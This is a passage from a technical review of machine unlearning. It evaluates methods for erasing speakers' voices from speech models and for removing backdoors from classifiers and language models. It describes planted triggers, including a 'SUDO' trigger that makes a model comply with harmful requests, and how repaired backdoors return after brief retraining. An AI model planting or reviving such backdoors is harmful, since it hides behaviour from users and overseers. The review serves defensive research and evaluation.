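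In the last column, the score for retained speakers rose to 74.8, five points above the retrained model, so their presence in the training data became easier to detect. Ok and colleagues treat a high value here as a sign that the erasure was selective, but it also means less privacy for the 95 retained speakers. Plain fine-tuning left the score at 70.8, which suggests that the unlearning losses caused the rise. The term that stabilises the retained speakers' embeddings may have made their identities more distinct.

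The attacker was also simple, a logistic regression that can separate members from non-members only by a flat boundary in the space of activations. SAID's loss doesn't require a speaker's recordings to move apart, despite the word "dispersion" in its name. They could move together to a new place, where a stronger attacker might still recognise them as a group.

### Deleting speakers from classifiers

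A speech recogniser encodes speaker identity only as a by-product, so a developer may be able to remove it without harming the main task. This is harder in speaker identification, where the features that distinguish a forgotten person also distinguish everyone else. Cheng and Amiri tested five unlearning methods on this problem with recordings of 1,211 people. The table gives their results for forgetting all of a speaker's data, averaged over seven networks and forget sets of 1% to 10%. SalUn is a form of random labelling that changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

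| Method | Accuracy, forgotten speakers | Accuracy, retained speakers | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 14.5% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Random labels | 40.9% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Bad Teaching | 41.4% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| SCRUB | 39.3% | 40.2% | 37.4% |
| SalUn | 44.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |

None of the methods was selective. Even with random labels, the best method, accuracy was only 12 points lower on forgotten speakers than on retained ones, and the network lost over a third of its accuracy on retained speakers. These averages may combine networks that collapsed with networks that barely changed. Unlearning spoken keywords worked better. With random labels, accuracy was 24.2% on forgotten keywords and 63.1% on retained ones.

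Cheng and Amiri also tested the removal of single recordings, and I think they judge some of those results too harshly. They expect accuracy on the removed recordings to fall to chance, but a network retrained without them would still recognise most of them because it had learned from similar recordings. In keyword spotting, random labels left accuracy on removed recordings at 95.1%, close to the original network's 96.1% on its test set and about what retraining should produce. The failure to forget whole speakers is more serious, because a network retrained without a speaker could not identify that person.

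In one variation that did better, Cheng and Amiri weighted each training example by comparing its loss with a running average, and accuracy on the forget set dropped from 44.7% to 17.3%. They say this preserved performance on retained data but give no figure, so the improvement is hard to judge.

A more recent attempt edits the weights directly. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *QR-Erase*, record how each layer's weights change in training on the forget set and on the retain set. They remove from the first set of changes every direction that also occurs in the second, and subtract what remains from the model. If the columns of $Q_f$ and $Q_r$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two sets of changes, the step that protects the retained speakers is

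$$\widetilde{Q}_f = (I - Q_r Q_r^{\top})\,Q_f$$

CORTIS uses the same kind of projection to protect earlier erasures. Lizzo and Heck followed Cheng and Amiri's set-up with a larger collection of speakers and two networks. When they confined the subtraction to layers with above-average changes, accuracy on the forget set fell from 53.1% to 15.7%. This is surprising, because editing all the layers includes these subtractions and adds others. As in the recogniser, it seems to matter a great deal where the network is edited. These accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because here an answer counts as correct if the right speaker is among the network's top five guesses.

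Voice assistants present a milder version of the problem. They classify what a user wants, such as playing music or setting an alarm, and should still do so for people whose data they have unlearned. *Alexa, can you forget me?* (Koudounas, Savelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnSLU-BENCH, a benchmark for this case. It covers English, Italian, German and French, tests the removal of all of a speaker's data, and compares eight unlearning methods with a retrained model.

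On SLURP, a varied English dataset, the original wav2vec 2.0 model had a perfect F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts all intents equally) on the forgotten speakers' training recordings. The retrained model scored 0.711 on them, close to its 0.707 on unseen speakers. Membership inference scored 0.628 on the original model and 0.506 on the retrained one. After unlearning with the eight methods, the scores ranged from 0.603 to 0.648, so the best method closed only a fifth of the gap and some widened it. On a simpler set of English commands, there was almost nothing to erase, since membership inference scored 0.508 on the original model and 0.503 on the retrained one.

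Excessive forgetting also appears in the benchmark. On one Italian model, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set reduced the F1 score on forgotten speakers to 0.001. But it also left those speakers almost completely exposed, raising the membership score from 0.632 to 0.932, compared with 0.532 for the retrained model.

Koudounas and colleagues rank the methods by a single number that combines closeness to the retrained model in membership, task accuracy and speed, so a method can rank high even if it has erased very little. Gradient ascent on the forget set alone comes first in nine of ten comparisons, largely because it is so fast. On SLURP with wav2vec 2.0 it was 1,748 times faster than retraining, but the model kept an F1 score of 0.986 on the forgotten speakers. The formula also squares the remaining share of the membership gap, which gives the method an efficacy of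 about 0.36 instead of 0.20 when four fifths of the gap is still open.

A developer who no longer has the other speakers' recordings may have to work from the forget set alone, meaning only the recordings to be removed. In *Machine Unlearning in Speech Emotion Recognition via Forget Set Alone*, Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) trained an emotion recogniser on wrong labels for these recordings and added slightly altered copies to stand in for the missing data. Average recall on the test set fell from 0.897 to 0.856 when they removed 10 recordings from one speaker. It was at most 0.384 when they removed 100, so the method could hardly be used to remove everything a regular user had said.

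The length of the original training also affects how well unlearning works. Koudounas and colleagues stopped training the SLURP model at different points and applied the same combined method each time. After 11 epochs, unlearning lowered the membership score from 0.593 to 0.480, slightly below the retrained model's 0.492. After 60 epochs, the score fell only from 0.628 to 0.611, while the retrained model scored 0.506. They attribute this to overfitting, which ties the model more closely to individual speakers. Stopping early would make later unlearning requests easier to meet, but the unlearned model would perform much worse on new speakers. Its F1 score on them was 0.499 after 11 epochs and 0.696 after 60.

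## Testing whether the backdoor or the voice is gone

Evaluating an erasure means checking whether the behaviour still appears, whether the network still contains a trace of it, and whether it comes back with little effort. Attack success rate and speaker similarity measure only the first. A network can stop misreading stop signs that have a sticker on them while its hidden activations still encode the sticker. A little more training may then be enough to make the network assign those signs to the attacker's chosen class again.

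### Traces in the activations

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for such traces in image classifiers. They compare three networks: the backdoored one, the repaired one, and a clean one that never had the backdoor. In each layer of the backdoored network they pick out the neurons that react most to the trigger. They then measure how similarly the same neurons respond to triggered images in the other two networks, on a scale where identical responses score 1. If $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity to the backdoored network in layer $l$, the "backdoor existence coefficient" over $N$ layers is

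$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. If the clean network had a similarity of 0.40 in some layer and the repaired one 0.85, that layer would contribute 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

Across several attacks and defences, the coefficient stayed high even where attack success had fallen almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors lie dormant. But the coefficient may be high partly because the repaired network started from the backdoored network's weights, so a given neuron probably does much the same job in both. A clean network trained separately may use that neuron for something unrelated. If so, the coefficient would be fairly high after any light repair, whether or not the backdoor survived.

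### Whether the backdoor returns after brief retraining

A relearning test gives more direct evidence. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, most of them clean and a few with the trigger and the attacker's label. There were less than 1% as many triggered images as had been used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. A clean network hardly learns a backdoor from so few examples, so if attack success rises sharply in a repaired network, some of the backdoor must have survived the repair.

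Every ordinary defence tested failed. Attack success was very low after the repair but rose quickly during the retraining, on different datasets and network designs. For two of the best defences by the usual measures, the pruning method ANP and the fine-tuning method FST, it returned to about 82% and 85% on average. I-BAU also failed, as did BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore the reconstruction.

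Training on the attacker's real trigger with correct labels did keep attack success low, even after relearning. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, it cut average attack success from 99.09% to 1.34%, and the relearning test raised it only to 2.22%. The contrast with BTI-DBF suggests that an inexact reconstruction of the trigger, like those that succeeded in Neural Cleanse, may stop the network from responding to the trigger but leave much of the backdoor in place.

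The test favours the one defence that passed it, because the retraining images contain exactly the trigger that this defence had taught the network to ignore. The network has to overcome that earlier training before it can relearn the attacker's label. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out other patterns that produce the attacker's class, like those Abad and colleagues found after the same kind of repair.

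Few attackers can retrain a model that someone else has repaired. But Zhu and colleagues found that changing only the input can sometimes reactivate a backdoor, as did Min, Qin and colleagues.

### Paths between models in weight space

To explain why most repairs are so easy to undo, Min, Qin and colleagues mix the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

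As $t$ goes from 1 to 0, the mixture moves in a straight line from the repaired network's weights to the backdoored network's, and attack success is measured at points along the line. For most defences, attack success had passed 20% by the time backdoored weights made up a little more than half of the mixture. For the network trained on the real trigger, it was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

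Min, Qin and colleagues argue that ordinary defences stop too early. In their account, training ends as soon as attack success is low, while the network is still close to the region where the backdoor works, so a few steps of retraining lead back into it. The measurement along the straight line doesn't prove this on its own, because retraining may take a different path. Better evidence comes from a defence they designed to move the network further from that region.

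This defence, Path-Aware Minimization, uses the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs, together with clean images, all with correct labels. At each step it computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network, then applies that gradient to the current weights $W$:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2};\, x\right),\, y\right)\right]$$

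$\rho$ is the length of the step back. If a network had two weights, with $W = (3, 4)$, $W_0 = (0, 0)$ and $\rho = 0.5$, training would compute the gradient at (2.7, 3.6). At $W$ itself, the network may already classify the triggered images correctly, which leaves almost no gradient. Closer to $W_0$, the trigger still has some effect, so the loss is higher and training continues to push the weights away from $W_0$.

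The table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. The last column compares clean accuracy after the repair with that of the backdoored network.

| Network and data | Attack success, no repair | True trigger, after relearning | Path-Aware Minimization, before relearning | Path-Aware Minimization, after relearning | Path-Aware Minimization, change in clean accuracy (points) |
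|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% poison | 99.09% | 2.22% | 2.24% | 4.55% | −1.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 10% poison | 99.68% | 3.02% | 1.41% | 3.73% | +0.22 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 5% poison | 99.38% | 3.25% | 1.23% | 4.97% | −1.76 |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10, 5% poison | 96.32% | 2.18% | 1.43% | 4.52% | −1.84 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 5% poison | 97.30% | 0.50% | 0.21% | 0.95% | −3.27 |
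| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, 5% poison | 98.63% | 0.88% | 1.56% | 7.48% | −4.87 |

BTI-DBF used the same reconstructed triggers and failed the test, so the step back towards $W_0$ probably explains the difference. The step lowers accuracy, by nearly five points on Tiny ImageNet, and a larger $\rho$ lowers it further. Min, Qin and colleagues also used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. They report that results changed little once $\rho$ was above 0.3.

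*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) later repeated the relearning test on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Path-Aware Minimization worked against sticker and warped-image triggers but not reliably against three other attacks, including Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, and SIG, which uses a faint wave pattern. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which does well when judged only by attack success, failed the relearning test. With the paper's own method, BI-BAU, the average attack success rate after relearning was 12.48%.

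*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) also bases a defence on paths between models. It uses the fact that swapping neurons within a layer, together with their connections, does not change a network's output. The method is meant to raise the loss on poisoned examples while preserving accuracy on the main task, and it also suits models trained without labels.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extended the test to models that combine images and text, retraining repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. In models repaired by fine-pruning or another pruning method, 50 samples were enough to restore high attack success. Attack success rose much more slowly in models repaired by OrthoPurify, which removes certain directions from the weights. The paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild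 the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor, but the experiment compared OrthoPurify only with the two pruning methods and an unrepaired model.

### Why general data-deletion methods struggle with poison

All of these defences target backdoors. An owner who has found the poisoned examples could instead treat them as an ordinary deletion request and run a general unlearning algorithm. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such algorithms and gave each the complete list of poisoned examples. The algorithms included gradient ascent, SCRUB, Selective Synaptic Dampening and plain further training on the remaining data. Each could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, and some runs were limited to less.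 The models were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews.

They used four kinds of poison. Targeted poison makes an image classifier misread particular test images. A text backdoor makes GPT-2 give the attacker's verdict on reviews that contain a trigger word such as "Disney". Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on everything. The fourth kind, Gaussian poison, does no harm and serves only as a test for traces. The researchers add random noise $\xi$ to some training images and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original, noise-free image and compare it with the noise:

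$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero. If the noise has left a mark on the weights, the average is higher. An auditor can set a threshold that only 1% of fresh noise patterns exceed, and then count how many of the patterns from training exceed it.

No algorithm matched retraining on every kind of poison. Most seemed to have erased the Gaussian poison according to a standard membership inference test, which uses only the loss on each example, but the noise test still detected traces of it after every algorithm.

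Results also varied with the type of poison and the model. On CIFAR-10, 1,250 indiscriminately poisoned images had lowered test accuracy to 69.62%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% of a retrained network, but usually failed against targeted and Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, in the indiscriminate test, but reduced the effects of targeted and Gaussian poison on the same type of network. It gave no similar improvement on GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that SCRUB raised accuracy to 84.15% in the indiscriminate test, although they also write that it failed completely against this type of poison.

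There are two proposed explanations for why a backdoor can survive unlearning. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a small unlearning budget may not be enough to move them back. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the gradients of clean data, so training on clean data hardly reverses the change. Both held in experiments with linear and logistic regression, where the best solution is unique and easy to compare. It is less certain that they hold in a full network, but the second would explain why fine-tuning on clean data so often leaves a backdoor intact.

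In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) got better results on an easier problem. They added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of the total, and relabeled them as class 0. With all the poisoned images identified, most of the roughly 20 methods they ran lowered attack success and kept clean accuracy high. There were five exceptions. L-CODEC made the network assign every image to class 0, which gave 10% clean accuracy and almost 100% attack success. The other four came from a 2023 unlearning competition.

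The ranking changed when the poison was swapped labels instead of a backdoor. FCS and NIU, two of the competition entries that had failed on the backdoor, were among the most effective methods with 2,500 swapped labels. Some other methods restored test accuracy, but the network still gave the swapped labels for the poisoned images.

The results probably differ from Pawelczyk's mostly because the poison was different. A visible patch in a tenth of the images is a simple pattern, whereas targeted poison consists of subtle changes with no common trigger. The backdoor test in *MUBox* also measured only attack success and clean accuracy, so some backdoors that appeared to be removed might return after relearning.

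Methods built for triggers have an advantage over general deletion algorithms because they target the trigger pattern instead of a list of examples. Training on triggered images with correct labels supplies gradients along the trigger direction, which clean data do not, and it compensates for poisoned images the defender has missed. General deletion algorithms were designed for privacy requests, in which, as Schoepf and colleagues point out, the model owner knows all the data to be forgotten.

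Trigger-based defences lose their advantage when there is no trigger. Poison aimed at a single photograph leaves no pattern for the defender to insert, so deletion or retraining may be the only options. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not run trigger-based defences for comparison, so the contrast comes from separate experiments with different attacks.

### Whether an erased voice comes back

Kim and colleagues used teacher guidance to erase ten speakers from a Voicebox model, then ran a relearning test on it. They assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and some recordings of those speakers, and trained the model on the recordings.

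| Model | Training steps | Similarity, protected speakers | Similarity, others | Word error rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| After erasure | – | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.5% |
| Retrained on 15 minutes per speaker | 36,250 | 0.735 | 0.303 | 4.2% |
| Retrained on 1 minute per speaker | 14,500 | 0.162 | 0.226 | 4.6% |

With 15 minutes of audio per person, the voices came back completely, but the model became much worse at copying anyone else. Kim and colleagues argue that this is not a real recovery, because the attacker has only built a speech generator for ten people and could have used any ordinary text-to-speech model to do that. With one minute per person, the voices did not return, and the researchers conclude that someone with only a short sample, such as a telephone fraudster, could not undo the erasure.

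The first argument is reasonable but needs a comparison, since a relearning test is informative when it shows whether the erased model learns faster than a model that never had the ability. Kim and colleagues didn't train an ordinary text-to-speech model on the same 15 minutes, so it's unknown whether the erased model learned faster. The damage to other voices also wouldn't stop an attacker who wants only one voice.

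The one-minute result is weak evidence that the model forgot the protected speakers, because the retraining largely destroyed its ability to copy any voice. Similarity for other people fell from 0.631 to 0.226, and a model in that state would fail on the protected speakers whether or not it had forgotten them. The experiment does not show whether the voices would return with gentler training, a few minutes of audio instead of one, or training that preserves the general ability to copy voices. Training that preserves this ability brought an erased voice back in the later study of successive requests, so teacher guidance evidently leaves a voice recoverable under some conditions.

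### What speaker-verification tests miss

Every similarity in that table comes from one speaker-recognition network, and voices can differ in ways that such a network barely detects. The best evidence of this comes from classical speaker anonymisation, in which a system disguises recordings. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2025) argue in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, a study from the French research institute Eurecom and the company Orange, that the usual tests overstate privacy. Anonymisation systems mostly replace timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes two voices on the same note, and leave much of a speaker's rhythm, intonation, accent and style unchanged.

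To measure these remaining cues, researchers gave each of more than a million recordings the timbre of one of 99 other people, chosen at random, but kept its original timing. They then trained recognition networks to identify the original speakers. Because timbre was now of little use, the networks had to rely mainly on other cues. Some networks were built on ECAPA-TDNN, the design in the standard VoicePrivacy test, and others on WavLM, a larger network pretrained on much more speech.

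The table shows equal error rates, where 50% would mean perfect anonymity. B3, B4 and B5 are baseline systems from the 2024 VoicePrivacy challenge, and T10-2 is a competitor's entry. In the first three columns, the attacker retrains the recognition network on speech disguised by the same system. In the last column, the network was trained only on the timbre-converted recordings, and the attacker disguises only the reference samples.

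| Anonymisation system | Standard test | WavLM, ordinary training | WavLM, trained on cues beyond timbre | WavLM, cues beyond timbre, no retraining on disguised speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 28.1% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.5% | 14.8% | 30.7% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 22.5% | 23.2% | 38.3% |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 32.2% | 29.2% | 14.4% |

For B5, the best of the baselines, the error rate falls by about a third, from 34% to 23%. This drop comes more from the stronger network than from the special training, since WavLM does about equally well with and without it. Bakari and colleagues suggest that an attacker who retrains on disguised speech learns to use the remaining cues anyway. The special training helps much more when the attacker doesn't retrain, lowering WavLM's error rate against B4 from 44.5% to 32.0%.

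T10-2 is nearly the most private system in the study by the standard test, but a network trained on cues beyond timbre got the error rate down to 14.4% without training on T10-2's output. The last column therefore suggests that T10-2 hides such cues poorly, although Bakari and colleagues suppose that it hides them especially well because their retrained networks did relatively poorly against it. The column also shows that the attacker the challenge treats as strongest is not always the strongest.

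Bakari and colleagues acknowledge that some timbre may have survived the conversion, and that they don't yet know how much rhythm, accent or intonation each contributes. They tested disguised recordings, but speech generators could have the same problem. The Voicebox model of Kim and colleagues sets the length of each sound with a separate network, which the unlearning loss does not change. If that network picks up a person's rhythm from the sample, the output could keep that rhythm after the erasure, and a similarity score based mainly on timbre would not detect it.

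### What to measure

These failures all happened because the developers tested for the harm they had trained against. Measuring attack success, for example, does not reveal the trigger shifting that gradient ascent can cause. SAID's good result on membership inference likewise came from a simple attacker that used the same kind of speaker information SAID had altered.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a defence that plants a practice backdoor and then removes it, using a model that finds documents for AI search agents. The practice trigger brought up its target document 100% of the time after planting and never after removal, but the attacker's original backdoor still worked. Only a test with the original trigger revealed the problem. The defence was designed for image classifiers, so this failure doesn't refute it in general.

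A sound evaluation would therefore report several measures, each with a reference value.

| What to find out | For a backdoor | For a copied voice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the behaviour still appears | Attack success, and triggered accuracy on inputs from every class, next to a retrained reference model | Similarity from several recognition networks, including one trained on cues beyond timbre; listeners' ratings; worst-case similarity to protected speakers, next to the value for unrelated people |
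| Whether a trace remains | Activations on triggered inputs, next to those of a network repaired with the true trigger | Success of new attackers of several kinds, trained after the erasure |
| Whether it returns | Attack success after retraining on growing numbers of poisoned examples, next to a clean model | Similarity after retraining on growing amounts of audio, next to an ordinary text-to-speech model, and after later erasure requests |
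| What else changed | Clean accuracy for each class | Similarity and word error rate for other speakers, including similar-sounding ones; word error rate for protected speakers |

A single summary score is a poor test of whether unlearning worked. In one *MUBox* experiment, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei removed a fifth of the images of one class and measured how many of them a membership attacker then took for unseen. After SalUn, the attacker took 0% for unseen when it used the correctness of the predictions and 99.3% when it used their confidence. For the retrained network, the figures were 6.6% and 13.7%. Distance in weight space was no better. Selective Synaptic Dampening cut test accuracy to 82.37% and another method barely changed the network's behaviour, yet both left the network at a distance of 0.0208 from the retrained one.

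Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, found that leading defences work well when the clean images used for the repair are high-quality and come from the same source as the training data, and much worse when they come from elsewhere. Most published tests use images from the original dataset, so a customer who downloads a trained network and has to collect their own photographs of traffic signs will probably get a weaker repair than those tests show.

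## Which properties make these targets erasable

Some of these erasures held up under testing and others failed. The differences suggest five properties that could explain why a developer can remove a backdoor or a voice and still have a usable model.

| Property | Backdoor | Copied voice |
|---|---|---|
| The unwanted behaviour has a recognisable condition | The input contains the trigger | The sample comes from a protected speaker |
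| The developer knows the right behaviour under that condition | The correct label, or the usual reply to the same prompt | The same words in another voice |
| Few directions or components carry the behaviour | A trigger direction or a few attention heads | A small speaker subspace |
| They overlap little with what the model needs | Ordinary classification, language and refusals | Speech sounds and other people's voices |
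| A program can score success | Attack success rate, triggered accuracy | Speaker similarity, word error rate |

### The condition and the right behaviour

Even a backdoor trigger can cover more inputs than the exact string that was planted. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the French switch that Gaperon-8B's developers had planted. Its trigger is three Latin words, or nine tokens. In the planted order, the words switched the language 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, while complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across the words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. A defender who trains on the exact string therefore has to hope that the erasure spreads to the other orders that work.

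A speaker's voice covers a much larger set of inputs than a backdoor trigger does, and that set has no clear boundary. With 100 protected speakers, training mostly failed even though the developers had a suitable training target for each, so the difficulty was probably in telling whether a voice belonged to a protected speaker. A speech recogniser doesn't need to make this distinction, since its developer can try to remove every speaker's identity, but a speech generator must still be able to copy other people's voices.

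The right behaviour is easy to obtain in both problems, because the original model supplies it when the condition is missing from the input. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write the goal for a language model as

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ is the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the repaired one. Teacher guidance does the same for speech when the original model reads a text without a voice sample. The KL method had no such target, and the generator it produced answered protected speakers with something close to noise.

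### Speaker and phonetic subspaces

If a few directions in a model's representations encode only the unwanted information, a developer can delete those directions without specifying a right answer. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) looked for such directions in three networks, two trained with contrastive predictive coding (CPC) and one with autoregressive predictive coding (APC). All three learn from unlabelled speech by predicting the next few 10-millisecond frames of audio.

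Liu, Tang and Goldwater averaged the activations for each of 40 people, and separately for each of 39 phones (individual speech sounds). They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which each set of averages differs most. In the larger CPC network, they compared each of the top 20 speaker directions with the phone direction closest to it. The absolute cosine averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26, where 0 means a right angle. They had expected this because who is speaking and what they say vary independently, so a network that predicts speech well should represent the two separately.

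To remove a speaker direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation vector $z$, they subtract the part of $z$ that lies along it:

$$z' = z - (z^{\top}v)\,v$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the speaker direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the phone direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, at a right angle to it. Anna's "a" is at $(2.8, 4.6)$ and Ben's is at $(-0.4, 2.2)$. Their components along $v$ are 5 and 1. Subtracting $5v$ from the first and $v$ from the second moves both to $(-1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice the phone direction. This removes the difference between the speakers and leaves the sound intact. With its strength set to 1, TruS makes the same edit, except that it uses a separate direction for each protected person.

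A slight overlap does little harm. A phone direction with a cosine of 0.26 to $v$ would keep $\sqrt{1-0.26^2}$, or 97%, of its length. But overlaps with several speaker directions add up, and two of the strongest directions in the data separated men's voices from women's and also distinguished speech sounds.

Liu, Tang and Goldwater measured what was left by training linear classifiers to identify the speaker or the phone from a single frame. The table gives the classifiers' error rates for the same 40 people. The deleted subspace came from those people in the columns marked "own" and from 251 others in the next column. The last column is for a simpler method, which subtracts each recording's average activation from that recording.

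| Network | Speaker error, original | Speaker error, own | Phone error, original | Phone error, own | Speaker error, subspace from others | Speaker error, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, larger | 0.45% | 82.30% | 25.18% | 25.37% | 65.52% | 69.04% |
| CPC, smaller | 10.21% | 84.69% | 36.47% | 37.20% | 65.08% | 68.33% |
| APC | 15.47% | 85.47% | 36.29% | 36.75% | 69.48% | 76.37% |

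The phone error rose by less than one point, which is good evidence of little overlap. Liu, Tang and Goldwater overstate the result when they say that the projection removes nearly all the speaker information. With an error of 82.30%, the classifier still named the right person from one frame 17.7% of the time, about seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 people.

The subspace only partly carried over to unseen speakers. The classifier still identified about a third of them correctly, and the simpler method removed slightly more speaker information in all three networks. The projection preserved sounds better in the CPC networks. One test checks whether one person's "aba" is closer to a second person's "aba" than to the second person's "apa". In the larger network, the error on this test fell from 4.11% to 3.80% with the projection and to 4.03% with the simpler method.

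*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to six trained networks, including HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which the unlearning experiments on speech recognisers and voice assistants used. When Mohamed and colleagues deleted the speaker directions one at a time, all six networks kept most of the variance among the phone averages. Within each network, the layers that better separated speaker and phonetic information also gave better phone classification, with a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.78 in the five transformer networks.

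Phone accuracy tracked isotropy more closely, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.90. Isotropy is how evenly the phone averages spread over the available directions. An untrained HuBERT also reached fairly high separation in its last layers, so part of the separation may come from the network's design rather than from learning.

A single frame also contains information about neighbouring sounds. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) computed the direction that separates voiced from unvoiced sounds in the network WavLM, once for the current phone and once for the one before it. The two directions were nearly at right angles, and the same held for other phonetic features. They did not measure speaker information, but they suggest that such networks may keep many kinds of information apart. This separation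 could also limit what a speaker projection removes. If an accent shows in how one sound runs into the next, it may lie in the phonetic directions, which the projection does not remove.

All these networks analyse speech. A network that generates speech needs voices to be separable from each other as well as from the words, because erasing one voice must leave the others intact. In the larger CPC network, 57 directions held 98% of the variance among the 251 speakers. If a generator's speaker subspace is about that size, 100 protected people can't each have their own direction, and deleting all their directions would stop the model from copying anyone. This may be one reason training failed with 100 speakers.

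### How many components a backdoor uses

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, searched for the attention heads behind backdoors in two language models of about 7 billion parameters. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts. Then they ran the model on a clean prompt $x$, replaced the output $a_{ij}$ of one head with its average $\bar a_{ij}$, and measured how much more likely the attacker's answer $y'$ became:

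$$\text{CIE}(a_{ij}) = P(y' \mid x,\, a_{ij} = \bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so long answers don't score lower just because they are long. Finally, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts.

One of the three planted backdoors makes the model label world news as sport, another makes it give a fixed refusal after "Current year: 2024", and the third makes it comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains "SUDO". The last column of the table is for a different intervention, which subtracts the sum of the average outputs of the top 32 heads from the activations at the layer where this worked best.

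| Model | Backdoor | Attack success, no heads removed | 8 heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% | 1.61% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% | 4.69% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% | 0.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% | 0.00% |
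| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% | 25.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% | 55.86% |

The 32 heads are about 3% of the total. The paper's main claim is that removing them cuts attack success by more than 90%, and its later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats this. The claim holds for two of the six combinations, both on Llama-2. The fixed refusal mostly survived on both models. The vector worked better, and adding it to clean prompts activated the backdoors 26.56% to 100% of the time. The vector result is stronger evidence for a compact mechanism because the same vector could switch a backdoor on as well as off.

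Other studies locate backdoors in other components. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identifies the feed-forward layers as the most important part of the backdoor mechanism. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues traced about 62% of the trigger's effect to the last feed-forward layer. About ten attention heads in early layers assemble the trigger, each accounting for at most about 3% of the effect.

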